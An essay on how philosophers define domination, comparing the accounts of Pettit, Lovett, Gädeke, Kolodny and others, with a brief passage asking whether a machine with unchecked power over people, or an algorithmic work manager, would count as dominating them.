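# Domination: how philosophers and economists define it, and whether machines could dominate people

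## What domination is and what a definition of it has to explain

Domination is a relation of power in which one party is at the mercy of another. Philosophers use the word for the power of masters over slaves, tyrants over their subjects, and husbands over wives where law or custom gives husbands that authority. They agree on these examples much more than on what the examples have in common. Most of the current debate grew out of a revival of "republican" political thought led by the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, who hold that being free means having no master. "Republican" here refers to the Roman republic, not to any political party.

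### The kind master

Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, describes the standard test case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism*. The law lets a master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, so he could start whipping them tomorrow for no reason. But he means well and mostly leaves them alone. The question is whether the slaves are free.

On one long-established view, the non-interference view, they are free to a considerable extent. Its best-known statement is in Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), according to which I am free "to the degree to which no human being interferes with my activity". Liberty in this sense is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others, and a wider area means more liberty. Because only obstruction by people counts, someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air, or who cannot read because they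 are blind, lacks an ability but has not lost any freedom. Berlin counts even poverty as unfreedom only on the theory that other people's arrangements keep the poor person poor.

Berlin accepted what the view implies about unchecked rulers. He distinguished how far a government interferes with people from who governs them, so he thought a "liberal-minded despot" could leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom, conceivably more than a democracy would. If that is true of the despot's subjects, it seems to be true of the kind master's slaves as well.

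Republicans think this gets slavery badly wrong, and Lovett draws out two further consequences to show why. A kind master's slaves would have to be freer than an abusive master's, and a slave who slowly learned to read his master's moods, and so stayed on his good side, would become freer every year. These slaves are better off than they might have been, but it seems odd to call them freer. Algernon Sidney wrote in 1698 that a man is a slave even if he serves "the best and gentlest man in the world", a line that the World Socialist Movement's *Freedom as non-domination* quotes. Republicans think the master's power makes the slave unfree, even when the master doesn't use it.

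*Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out two replies to this case from Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the non-interference view. The first is that the master closes off some combinations of actions. A slave who is left in peace only so long as he bows cannot both go about his business and refuse to bow. The second is that people under unchecked power are, other things equal, more likely to be interfered with later, and that this likelihood reduces their freedom now. Republicans answer that a sufficiently kind master could make the probability as low as anyone likes and would still be a master.

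Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, thinks Carter and Kramer concede too much. The walls of a cell interfere with a prisoner the whole time, even if the prisoner sits still all day and never touches them, because they restrict what the prisoner can do. Goldwater argues that enslavement works the same way, so a slave with a non-interfering master is as impossible as a prisoner with a non-interfering cell. If so, the slave is unfree on Berlin's view, without any appeal to republican ideas.

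This reply works well for slavery, since being a slave means living behind a set of standing legal barriers. It is less obviously helpful where somebody has power over another person but has not yet put up any barrier. Pettit's favourite modern example of this, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets them say whatever they like at election time. Pettit says that the employee has latitude but lacks liberty, because they speak by permission. It remains disputed whether republicans have found a separate kind of freedom here or only a good reason to want non-interference made secure.

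### Masters, citizens and states

The word "domination" comes from slavery. The Romans, as Pettit recounts, used *dominatio* for the relationship that made the *servus*, or slave, dependent on the will of the *dominus*, or master. The opposite of the slave was the *liber*, the free person, who could make a standard range of choices under the protection of the law, whatever anyone else wished. Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books, traces the same contrast through Roman law and history. The *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law, divides all people into the free and the enslaved and defines slavery as subjection to someone else's dominion. The historian Livy describes having liberty as being "in your own power". Few Romans were in that position, and Pettit's *Neo-Liberalism and Neo-Republicanism* lists slaves, women and anyone else under a domestic master among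 those who could not be free.

The Roman sources are not consistent, however. In *Two notions of liberty revisited* (The Anarchist Library), the anthropologist David Graeber observes that the *Digest* also defines freedom, next to its definition of slavery, as the natural ability to do whatever one wishes unless force or law prevents it. This sounds similar to Berlin's view. Medieval commentators noticed that even slaves can do whatever nobody stops them from doing, so by this definition everyone is free.

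A state can be in the master's position, just as a private person can. Republicans call domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Domination*, 2018). Lovett's example of *imperium* is a colony whose imperial rulers don't bother to govern it. The colonists win their independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. On the non-interference view they have become less free, which many people find hard to believe. Joseph Priestley made the republican point about the lightly taxed American colonies in 1769, when he wrote that if England had the power to make them pay one penny, it could use the same power to take their last.

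Skinner finds the argument in the English Civil War. Critics of Charles I objected both to particular abuses and to the royal prerogative itself, the king's discretionary power to override civil rights in times of necessity. They argued that if the king could lawfully take away their liberties whenever he judged it necessary, they held those liberties by his grace and not by right, which was the condition of slaves.

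### Pettit's definition

Most of the literature starts from the definition in Pettit (1997), which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) reproduces. Under this definition, one party has dominating power over another to the extent that (1) it has a capacity for interference, (2) it can use that capacity "on an arbitrary basis", and (3) the interference would affect particular choices open to the other party.

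Pettit counts four things as interference with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination illustrates the first three with a bicycle. If I wreck your bicycle by driving over it, I remove your option of riding it. If I slash a tyre, I replace that option with the worse one of riding it after paying for a repair. If you are easily cowed and I tell you that only idiots ride bicycles, I misrepresent the option, and you may leave the bicycle in the shed even though it works. If I convincingly tell you that I will slash the tyre if you cycle to tonight's meeting, I make a credible threat. Pettit notes that Carter and Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference.

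The capacity in the first clause need not be used, so the definition covers the kind master. But it must be a real capacity, more or less ready for use. Gädeke gives the example of a robber who has left his gun at home. He might come to dominate the people in the park, but he does not dominate them now. Nor does a visitor who has a gun in their bag without knowing it, because nobody can choose to use a power they are unaware of having. The dominated person, however, need not know about the power. Pettit imagines someone who discovers only afterwards that another person had such a power over them, and says that they were unfree all along. The seventeenth-century writers Skinner discusses put more weight on awareness. On his reading, they thought that knowing you live under such a power is itself what takes away your liberty.

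"Arbitrary", in the second clause, describes a power that its holder can use at will. Pettit distinguishes this arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to do something wrong, and he now often says "uncontrolled" instead. The word does not mean unjust. It does not mean random either, since a slave who learned to predict his master would then be escaping domination. A judge who is bound by effective controls can lock people up without dominating them, because the judge cannot use that power at will. Domination without interference is also possible. Republicans disagree about exactly which controls are enough.

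This definition leaves out non-arbitrary interference, which people plainly care about too. Lovett imagines a community that regulates its members' lives in every detail, always by publicly known and non-arbitrary rules. Nobody there is dominated under this definition, but most of us would still hate to live there. Republicans have mostly concluded that non-interference has some value of its own, which seems right, and it means that a situation can be bad even if nobody in it is dominated.

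The third clause ties domination to particular choices. An employer may have power over what I say about politics but not over whom I marry. Controlling one trivial choice of mine is not enough to dominate me as a person. Pettit appeals here to the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. His rule of thumb is that people have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

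### Five demands on a definition

Pettit's definition has many rivals, and choosing among them requires some idea of what a definition is for. The later sections test the definitions against five demands found in the literature.

1. It has to cover the central cases: slavery, tyranny and patriarchal marriage. Some theorists treat failure here as enough to sink a theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the subject. The marriage case has its own version of the kind master, and Prospect's *Book review* of one of Pettit's later books retells it: Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, denies his wife Nora nothing, and she lives under his thumb all the same.

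2. It has to leave out bad weather and disease. A snowdrift against my front door keeps me in as surely as a neighbour who locks it, but only the neighbour has done something to me that I can complain of. The non-interference view draws this line in the same place. Of course, other people can make storms and illnesses much worse than they need be, and then there may be somebody to complain about.

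3. It must not turn out that everyone dominates everyone. A class of students could, if they all joined in, drive their professor from the room, and any strong person could knock down most weaker ones. If every such possibility were domination, nobody could ever be rid of it, and there would be little point in calling it an injustice. Theorists call this the problem of "cheap domination".

4. It has to allow for degrees. Slavery is an extreme, and a person can be under someone's power to a lesser extent. Pettit's phrase "to the extent that" leaves room for this, although it does not supply a way of measuring.

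5. It has to explain why domination is a complaint, something that gives the dominated person cause for resentment. The same survey remarks that theorists more often assume this than explain it. Gädeke quotes one explanation from Pettit, that domination costs a person the ability "to command attention and respect". Meeting the demand does not require putting the word "unjust" into the definition. Plagiarism is always wrong, one might think, yet one can say what plagiarism is, passing off another's work as one's own, without mentioning right or wrong.

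It is hard for a definition to cover the central cases without counting too much as domination. To count the kind master as dominating, a definition has to include power that nobody uses, and unused power is everywhere. A narrower definition that requires actual interference would not count the students and the strong as dominating anyone, but it would also leave out the kind master, or at least need Goldwater's argument to include him. Most of the disagreement over definitions is about how to resolve this conflict. Goldwater cautions that when a theory has an absurd implication about a central case, the fault may lie in a further assumption that people have combined with the theory, and the theory may survive once they drop it.

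### Why machines make the choice matter

The choice of definition may matter more for machines than for human masters. Real slaveholders and tyrants interfered constantly, so they count as dominating people under every definition. A machine could come much closer to the philosophers' imaginary case. Suppose it had the power to overrule people in most of what they do, but reliably left them alone or stepped in only to help. On Berlin's account, they would be about as free as the subjects of his liberal-minded despot. On Pettit's account, they would have a master if the machine is an agent, meaning something that acts on purpose in light of what it represents as true. If it is not an agent, it can no more dominate anyone than a storm can, and any domination would have to come from the people who control it. Other theorists would say that a system can dominate people even with no agent in charge.

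Less exotic cases already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, in which an algorithm supervises warehouse and delivery workers. It sets their workloads and can cut their paid hours or dismiss them if they fall short of its standards, and they typically can't contest the outcome. This machine regularly uses its power, so the workers have plenty to object to on any view, but the definitions still differ on whether the algorithm, the company or the whole arrangement dominates them.

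They disagree about the remedy too. Lovett contrasts the old literature of advice to princes, which aimed to make rulers better people, with the republican aim of curbing either a master's power or other people's dependence on him. Someone who cares only about how likely interference is could be satisfied with a machine built to behave well, as long as they had good grounds to trust it, but a republican would want to know who could stop it.

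## Choosing a definition: what makes power dominating

Almost everyone accepts that a dominating power is in some way unchecked, but they disagree about what would count as a check. A master might have to answer to a written code, to a court that looks after his slaves' interests, or to the slaves themselves, and it isn't obvious which of these would free them. Some theorists think a definition should start from a person's standing in society rather than from checks. In their view, a check on someone else's power helps that person only if it changes their standing.

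Four cases show how the definitions differ. The kind master has legal power over his slaves but leaves them alone. A privileged group holds most of the power in its society, under published rules that favour it. A mugger points a gun at a passer-by. A mob boss demands protection money from the shops in a neighbourhood.

### From interests to control

In 1997 Pettit described arbitrary power as power that fails to track the interests of the people under it. He meant the interests those people avow, or readily would avow, not what an outsider judges to be good for them. But "arbitrary" can also naturally be read as "without good reasons", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination points out. On that reading, nobody could identify domination without first deciding which uses of power are reasonable.

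By 2012 Pettit preferred to define dominating power as power that the people subject to it do not control. This was partly a change of emphasis, since his 1997 book already linked arbitrariness to a lack of controls, but the two versions can give different results. Suppose a court forces a trustee to spend an heir's money exactly as the heir's avowed interests require, and the heir has no say in what the trustee or the court does. This is not domination on the earlier version, because the trustee's power has to track the heir's interests, but it is on the later one, because the heir has no share in controlling the trustee or the court.

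The check also has to come from outside the person who holds the power. Pettit says it must remove the option of interfering, replace it with a less attractive one, or make it unthinkable. A master's sincere resolution to behave well does not qualify. Pettit counts an inner obstacle only if it disables the master, as a deep neurosis might.

In his September 2026 restatement, Pettit says a person is dominated in a choice if another agent can interfere in it "at will, or more or less at will". He still distinguishes this from a power to interfere unreasonably, because even a master who interfered only for excellent reasons would have unchecked power. He thinks critics who miss this distinction wrongly conclude that his definition depends on value judgements. Whether anything checks the master is a question of fact, and people with very different moral views could agree on the answer.

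The state is the hardest case for a control theory. Hardly any individual citizen has meaningful control over their state, so the theory seems to imply that every democracy is a tyranny. Pettit doesn't settle for requiring a fair share of control, because fairness is a moral notion and he wants to keep those out of the definition. Instead, he considers three powers a state might have: to keep people inside its borders by force, to single out individuals without having to treat like cases alike, and to impose whatever laws it likes, provided they apply to everyone. A constitutional right to leave removes the power to keep people in, while the rule of law and independent courts restrict the power to single people out. Elections limit the choice of laws, as does the freedom to contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

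Pettit proposes that such a system protects each citizen well enough if the losers can put a decision down to tough luck. If the government decides to build a prison behind someone's house, for example, that person should have good reason to think that the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision even if the authorities had borne them no ill will. Pettit offers this as a sketch of how popular control could be possible and does not claim to show that real institutions could achieve it. The sketch also requires citizens to share control equally enough, in an adequate enough system, and it is hard to see how anyone could say what is enough without considering fairness.

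### Which choices count, and how much protection is enough

Pettit treats the domination of a person as the serious complaint, and he limits it to power over the basic liberties. The law has to define these liberties so that everyone can exercise all of them at once. The list can therefore include speaking in public but not silencing other speakers. It varies with technology and culture, and the choices Romans thought necessary for a free life were very different from ours. Equality matters in every version, and Pettit quotes Cicero's remark that if liberty "isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

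Pettit's rule of thumb, which he calls the eyeball test, is that people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear their power. Because the test depends on reasons rather than feelings, a timid man who cringes before a harmless neighbour counts as free, while a defiant slave who fears nobody does not. Deferring to somebody in the hope of winning their affection or patronage doesn't make a person unfree.

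People can pass the test without complete protection. They may need no defence against interference that carries only trivial penalties, and fear of disgrace may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their powers. The test is also not a definition. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* notes that it does not explain what unfreedom consists of, which on the republican view is subjection to other people's uncontrolled power.

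### Published rules

Lovett gave a less demanding answer in 2010. He held that power dominates unless effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it, and everyone concerned knows what they are. The people subject to the power don't need to have a say in them. Democracy may well be the best protection against domination, but Lovett thought a substantive argument should establish this, not the definition of the word.

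Lovett's main example is a privileged group. For historical, economic and cultural reasons, one group gains more power than the others and uses it directly over them, much to its own benefit. The others are too weak to challenge this, so they ask only that the group write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The group agrees, because the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks the subordinate groups now suffer less domination. They have surely gained something, because they can find out what the powerful may do to them and plan around it, and any member of the privileged group who goes further will have to face a judge.

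In 2010 Lovett was willing to say that Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, and apartheid in South Africa might have stopped being systems of domination if they had kept strictly to explicit rules. They would still have been oppressive, but for other reasons. This is hard to accept because apartheid looks like a central case of domination, and a theory of domination is much less useful if it doesn't count a law-abiding version of apartheid as domination.

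The political theorist Gwilym David Blunt distinguishes power whose source is personal from power that comes from a system that exists to benefit one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this distinction to Lovett's view, and it helps explain the trouble. If my neighbour has a huge stockpile of weapons and I have none, the source of his power is personal, and well-enforced public rules about weapons would deal with most of my complaint. Rules do less when the power comes from a system, because members of the group it benefits can often get the rules changed and nobody else can.

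Lovett's *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022) is more flexible. On its account, any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might count towards reducing domination. A law that let masters put slaves in the stocks but forbade whipping would then reduce domination a little. That seems right, and we can still say that a great deal of domination remains.

### Real interests

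Other theorists think Pettit was right to bring in interests in 1997 but should have meant people's real interests. Ian Shapiro connects domination with basic interests, meaning what someone needs to live as a normal adult in a contemporary democracy. He mostly lets local custom decide who may exercise power over whom. Parents, for example, can decide how to bring up their children, but may not deny them education or healthcare. Cécile Laborde appeals to what people have reason to value, which may differ from what they do value. Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend a version of Pettit's early view, on which power must track what is good for everyone as citizens.

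The appeal of these accounts is clearest when people have come to accept their own subjection. If a wife has learned to want only what her husband wants for her, a test based on her real interests can detect a problem that a test based on her stated interests will miss.

A moral account also has to separate domination from ordinary wrongdoing. Suppose a slaver tortures an enslaved woman, and she later gets the chance to torture him. It may be wrong for either to torture the other, but only the slaver can expect to get away with it. This suggests that to dominate people is roughly to be able to wrong them with impunity.

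Lovett objects that such accounts make the concept of domination redundant. If we knew what the common good was, we could just complain that the powerful were not serving it. One reply is that we would still want to be sure that power reliably served the common good, whoever held it, but that sounds like a worry about control again. People also disagree about what the common good is, so the losers in that argument will experience power exercised in its name as the imposition of someone else's will. Victoria Costa recommends a thinner standard, based on what common sense regards as wrong on the face of it. This works only where common sense is sound, which it is not in a society where most people think that husbands should rule their wives.

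Shapiro also differs from Pettit about unused power. Gädeke quotes his view that a capacity to interfere only "creates the potential for domination". But Shapiro regards vulnerability to domination as an injustice in itself, so he and Pettit might seek many of the same reforms.

### The power to impose one's will

If I reach the last free seat in a café before you do, I have interfered with your choice, and nothing you control stopped me. Christopher McCammon wants a definition of domination that excludes such trivial cases. He looks for a kind of power suited to coercion, and calls power "impositional" to the degree that it justifies confidence that one agent's will can simply replace another's. Masters and tyrants have such power because they can make refusal worse than obedience, even when obedience is almost unbearable.

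Courts can impose their will on people too, so McCammon adds a second condition, deliberative isolation, which means that those who hold power decide how to use it by their own view of what should be done and don't have to consider anyone else's. A whole group can be isolated in this way. Under Jim Crow, white people made laws without black people, and even the laws that restrained individual white citizens could strengthen white people as a group.

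This makes room for the privileged group, but it may leave out smaller things that people have reason to resent. Gädeke agrees that many everyday interactions are not domination, but she judges them by whether they express an unequal standing, not by how important they are. The philosopher Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, discusses her example of a taxi driver who passes a person of colour and picks up a white person standing behind them. The driver has not forced anyone to do anything, and the person passed over may not have wanted the taxi very badly, but Gädeke still thinks the incident expresses domination.

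### Status and systems

Pettit holds that the mugger dominates people, and Gädeke's own account starts by asking which people. If the capacity to interfere is enough, he dominates everyone he has noticed and could shoot, including a sunbather who has not seen him. If he dominates only the person with a gun to their head, then domination begins with actual interference, and the republican idea loses its distinctive claim that people can be dominated without being interfered with.

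To solve the puzzle, Gädeke looks at where the power comes from. The mugger's capacity to interfere is opportunistic because it depends on favourable circumstances, such as finding somebody alone, and disappears when someone who can stop him turns up. A husband's capacity under traditional marriage law is robust because law and custom maintain it, whether or not he is stronger than his wife. Gädeke counts only robust capacities as domination.

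So whether the mugger dominates anyone depends on the society around the park. If he is an ordinary criminal whom the police have yet to catch, he endangers everyone there but doesn't dominate them. If the society tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed, even those he never threatens. He still doesn't dominate the men, since he would be punished for attacking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reversed case, in which a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaver. He has power over the slaver for the moment, but he is still the one being dominated, because the law and customs of a whole society are against him.

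Domination of this sort takes more than two people to sustain. Police officers who ignore complaints and neighbours who blame the victim are what Gädeke calls peripheral agents, who help keep the dominator's power in place without having it themselves. The dominator occupies his position whether he likes it or not, so a husband who resents his legal privileges still has them.

Gädeke also recognises domination without a particular dominator. A woman in the sexist society might avoid relationships with men, work on a helpdesk for women and live in a women's community. No man would have power over her, but she would still meet advertisements, films and remarks in the street that treat women as objects, and she would have no authority to challenge the norms behind them. Pettit would say that she risks being dominated, but Gädeke says that she already suffers systemic domination, which, like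 interpersonal domination, is bad because it denies her standing as someone whose word counts.

Rafeeq Hasan goes further in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021). He argues that institutions dominate people, so slavery, rather than the master, dominates the slave, and labour law, rather than the boss, dominates the worker. He also argues that domination requires at least some belief in its legitimacy. If nobody had ever regarded slaveholders' power as legitimate in any way, he says, slavery would have been an institution of "mere force".

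Lovett argues against the idea that systems dominate, using an example quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A society's law allows people to own human beings, but the society has no slaves. Slaves later arrive from abroad, and eventually their masters repent and free them. Lovett expects us to agree that there was domination only while people were enslaved, although the law never changed. The example shows that a law on the books is not enough for domination. It is less effective against Gädeke, because the norms in her sexist society already disempower actual women, whereas Lovett's law at first applies to nobody.

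Gädeke argues against accepting opportunistic domination alongside robust domination. No institutions could rule out opportunistic crime, she says, so if it counted as domination, a free society could offer its members only a low probability of interference, which the non-interference view already offered. She also worries that in a racist and sexist society we would have to analyse a white man's mugging of a black woman in the same way as a black woman's mugging of a white man.

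Pettit can answer at least the first point. The eyeball test requires adequate protection, so a citizen protected by decent laws can be free in general even if a mugger dominates them for five minutes. In 2026 he still holds that a mugger dominates the victim, by taking advantage of a chance opportunity. He could call both muggings domination and add that only one belongs to a wider pattern.

Gädeke limits her account to relations between human beings. She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it would not need anyone's support.

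Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, finds systemic domination useful for describing people who have no identifiable superior. An unemployed person has no boss but still ranks low in a hierarchy that gives employers more power. Kolodny replies by asking who the dominator is. According to Gädeke, the people who sustain sexist norms do not themselves dominate the woman who avoids men. The men whom the norms favour may have no power to affect her. Kolodny suggests that these men are a dominant group but not a dominating one, and that Gädeke has described social hierarchy rather than domination.

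### Kolodny's alternative: subordination

Kolodny sets out his own account of social hierarchy in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person, a condition he calls subordination. He suggests that our distaste for subordination is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by symbols and self-consciousness.

In Kolodny's examples, a man called Hyman can rank above a man called Loman in three ways. Hyman may have power over Loman, which Kolodny calls authority when it has become habitual and routine. He may have more power over other people than Loman has, as a member of a higher caste does. Or other people may hold him in higher regard than Loman, though he has done nothing to merit it, by showing him more respect and courtesy and being more willing to serve his interests.

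An inequality like this becomes subordination only when it affects what the people involved do or feel. Pettit lists the ways this can happen on Kolodny's account. Hyman might exercise his power. He might endorse it, for instance by welcoming it or by accepting gifts meant to placate him. Or Loman might submit, by fearing what Hyman could do, feeling grateful that he hasn't done it, or pretending to feel either. Even a mistaken belief that Hyman has power can be enough.

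Subordination also requires a relationship between individual, natural persons. Kolodny accepts that states and companies can have wills of their own and exercise power over people, but he thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below one of them.

Many inequalities are harmless, and Kolodny explains this with what he calls tempering factors. An inequality may be brief or easy to escape. It may be limited to a certain setting, as between flight attendants and passengers, or to certain matters, as between teachers and students. The two people may also be equals in some other recognised relationship. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases because none of these factors tempers them.

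The argument for the theory starts with an imaginary state that improves people's lives as much as they could demand and uses force only where it violates nobody's rights. Most of us would still think it had to justify its power over us. Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* under the same title, explains that on Kolodny's view the remaining complaint must be that the state places some people above others. The state itself can't be a superior, but the people in it can, because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". They avoid being superiors if impersonal reasons justify their power and guide their use of it, if their decisions bind them too, and if they answer to citizens who have equal influence over them.

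Kolodny thinks republicans have mixed up two complaints, one about the invasion of what is ours and the other about hierarchy. One of his cases makes it plausible that people can object to hierarchy in itself. Suppose the law punishes assaults on white people more severely and with more condemnation than assaults on black people, but both punishments deter equally well. The difference in punishment doesn't leave black people with less power or safety than white people. They still have a complaint, and it is hard to see how a theory of unchecked power could explain that complaint.

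### Pettit's reply

Pettit denies that republicans were trying to describe subordination, though he doesn't deny that it is bad. Kolodny holds that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination, and Pettit replies that a master, in both etymology and common usage, is someone with power over others. Once everybody knows about the power, the master will probably rank higher as well, but the people under him surely mind the power more than the rank. Pettit doesn't think slavery and caste can settle the matter, because they are wrong in so many ways that each side can find its own complaint in them.

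His better argument concerns the condition that subordination must register. If Hyman can end it by refusing to use or endorse his power, then Nora's problem in *A Doll's House* would be over, without any change in the law, once Torvald was entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps even regretted his legal powers. Loman could also end it by being indifferent or defiant, and Pettit draws the awkward conclusion that weak people who stay submissive would have themselves to blame. By contrast, good laws protect people from domination regardless of what anyone feels, much as antibodies make people immune to a disease whether or not they know they have them.

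On Kolodny's view, a change of heart in Torvald would not be enough to end Nora's subordination. She might go on fearing or thanking him, and he could not, on his own, stop other people from showing husbands more respect than wives. But if Nora and the neighbours changed too, Kolodny would have no complaint left about the marriage, while Pettit would still object to the law that gives Torvald power over her. Anyone who thinks a kind master's slaves have a complaint however everyone feels about it should side with Pettit here.

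Pettit raises a similar doubt about officials. If the powerful can end subordination by adopting the right attitude, officials who followed Kolodny's conditions of their own accord would not be anyone's superiors, even if no constitution required them to. He also finds equal influence undemanding, because it requires only that each vote would have the same chance of being decisive if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. A permanent minority could have equal influence in this sense. Wilson's account suggests that the book's democratic theory demands more. Kolodny also requires the people as a whole to be able to choose officials, overrule them and direct them, and Wilson thinks this may require short terms of office and large assemblies.

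Pettit and Kolodny disagree less about states and companies than they seem to. Pettit accepts that nobody can rank below a collective body. He takes this as a reason to separate the complaint about unchecked power from the complaint about rank, because an organisation can have unchecked power over people without being the sort of thing that outranks them. Kolodny also objects that domination by groups would be everywhere. Pettit thinks Kolodny reaches this conclusion by confusing a power that a group has with one that it might come to have.

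### The four cases compared

The verdicts below come from applying each account to the four cases. Where a theorist has not discussed a case, the verdict is what their definition implies.

| What makes power dominating | Kind master | Privileged group under published rules | Ordinary mugger | Mob boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing forces it to track avowed interests | Dominates | Dominates | Dominates | Dominates |
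| Those under it do not control it | Dominates | Dominates | Dominates | Dominates |
| No effective public rules constrain it | Dominates | Does not, or does so much less | Dominates | Dominates |
| It threatens basic or best interests | Dominates; for Shapiro, the slaves are only vulnerable | Dominates if the rules harm those interests | Dominates | Dominates |
| It can impose one side's will | Dominates | The group dominates; single members do so less | Dominates at gunpoint | Dominates |
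| Social norms and laws make it robust | Dominates | Dominates | Does not | Depends on why nobody stops him |
| It belongs to an institution | Slavery dominates, the master does not | The rules dominate | Does not | Does not |
| (Rival complaint) It subordinates a person | Subordinates if the power registers | Members subordinate individuals if it registers | Does not, because the encounter is brief | Subordinates while shopkeepers fear him |

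The case of the kind master causes these definitions the least trouble. Hasan attributes the domination to the institution rather than the master. This fits the fact that a master's power comes from the law, but it is strange to tell a slave that his owner does not dominate him. On Kolodny's account, the slaves' gratitude for being left alone would make them subordinate. They would avoid subordination only if the master took no satisfaction in his power and they felt nothing about it, and even then the law might lead other people to look down on them.

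Theorists who want a check on power to protect people from others' whims will judge the case of the privileged group differently from those who want a check to give people a say. Lovett's rules protect against whims, but only one side wrote them. Kolodny holds that a group cannot be a superior, so for him each subordinate group is beneath the individual members of the privileged group, not the group itself.

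Everyone in this debate agrees that the mugger wrongs his victim, but they disagree about whether the mugging is domination. Lovett has joined Pettit in saying that it is, and both think it is enough that the victim is at the mugger's mercy at the time. Gädeke asks whether the victim would still be at his mercy if the circumstances changed. Kolodny can explain the wrong as a threatened invasion of body and property, and on his view such a brief inequality does not make the mugger the victim's superior. The case seems to matter very little to the choice of definition, because each side can describe everything that is wrong with the mugging in its own terms.

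The mob boss is a more revealing case because he comes back every month, though he has no more legal right to the money than a mugger would. Hasan says explicitly that the boss does not dominate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Gädeke's view the same way. But Gädeke's view is less clear-cut than this suggests. She allows informal norms to support domination, and she describes a poor, racialised neighbourhood with organised crime and no police, in a state that otherwise works, as a pattern of domination. So she would want to know why the police never come. Blunt finds a norm even within the relationship, because the boss has made himself the one who sets its rules. Henry Richardson disagrees, because he thinks dominating people means changing their rights and duties without authority to do so. A boss with no legal or social backing can't change them, even if he believes he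 speaks for God.

Richardson's condition is too strict. A shopkeeper who pays extortionists every month for years, and is careful about what he says in the street, lives much like the subject of a petty tyrant. It would be odd to count only the tyrant's subject as dominated just because some people think the tyrant is entitled to the money.

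## Checking that the definition does not make everyone dominated

If a definition counts unused power as domination, it is hard to say which unused power it should exclude. Kramer, who defends the non-interference view, imagines a solitary giant who could overpower all of his neighbours but will never bother them. According to Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Kramer holds that the giant dominates his neighbours but leaves their freedom intact. Republicans can't separate domination from unfreedom in this way. If the kind master's slaves are unfree because he could interfere with them at will, the giant's neighbours are unfree too.

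A republican could accept that conclusion. Simpson points out that the real world has no such giants, and that a strong enough state could protect people from one. But almost everywhere I go, there are a dozen ordinary people who, acting together, would be stronger than I am.

### The coalition problem

Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, turns this worry into a general objection. Spelled out, it has four steps.

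1. Other people dominate me in a choice if they have unchecked power to interfere in it, even if they never use that power.
2. Whatever I want to do, some set of other people could stop me by acting together.
3. Often nothing holds these people back except that they don't want to stop me, and on the republican view goodwill is not a check.
4. So somebody dominates me in every choice I make, and the same is true of everyone else.

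Legal protection doesn't obviously stop the definition from making everyone dominated, because the police, judges and neighbours who would come to my aid could also combine against me. If everyone is dominated, even the freest citizen has a master in the same sense that a slave does.

Republicans replied that only actual coalitions dominate, not potential ones. In 2011, Christian List and Pettit specified that such a coalition must be a group agent, meaning a collective with shared aims and an organised way of acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the students who could drive out their professor. If they have agreed to chase her off campus the next time she sets an unexpected quiz, they may well dominate her. An ordinary class doesn't dominate her, even if every student despises her, because the students aren't organised to act on that feeling.

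Dowding thinks this reply means we can no longer tell who dominates whom by looking at institutions alone, because whether a coalition is actual or only potential depends on how its members are disposed to act and what they expect of one another. Later republicans have relied on expectations even more heavily.

### Simpson's dilemma

Restricting domination to group agents also conflicts with another part of republican theory. Pettit relies on the people to keep the state in check by being ready to resist it through votes, protests and, as a last resort, revolution. But the people are not a group agent, because nobody except the state's own representatives is entitled to speak for them, and the people have no way of reconciling their inconsistent opinions. Simpson concludes that republicans credit a large, unorganised collection of individuals with the power to bring down a government.

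Simpson calls such a collection a team. Its members can form a joint intention and act on it, but they have no standing organisation. He uses an example of Pettit's to argue that a team can have power before it forms. Some holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in difficulty, whom they could reach by linking arms in a chain. Someone shouts, "Can we save him?" The right answer seems to be yes, although they have not yet formed a chain and none of them could save him alone.

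Kolodny had suggested a test for power that gives a different answer. Someone has the power to do something if it would happen were they to decide to do it, with everyone else's will held fixed as far as possible. Applied to individuals, the test implies that no single holidaymaker can save the swimmer and no single citizen can control the government. Simpson therefore adds a test for groups, which imagines all the members deciding to act together while everyone else's will stays fixed. By this test the people have the power to control the government, but almost any crowd that might attack me also has the power to do so.

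If unorganised people have the powers they would have by acting together, potential mobs dominate everyone. If they lack those powers, nobody can check the state, so the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible.

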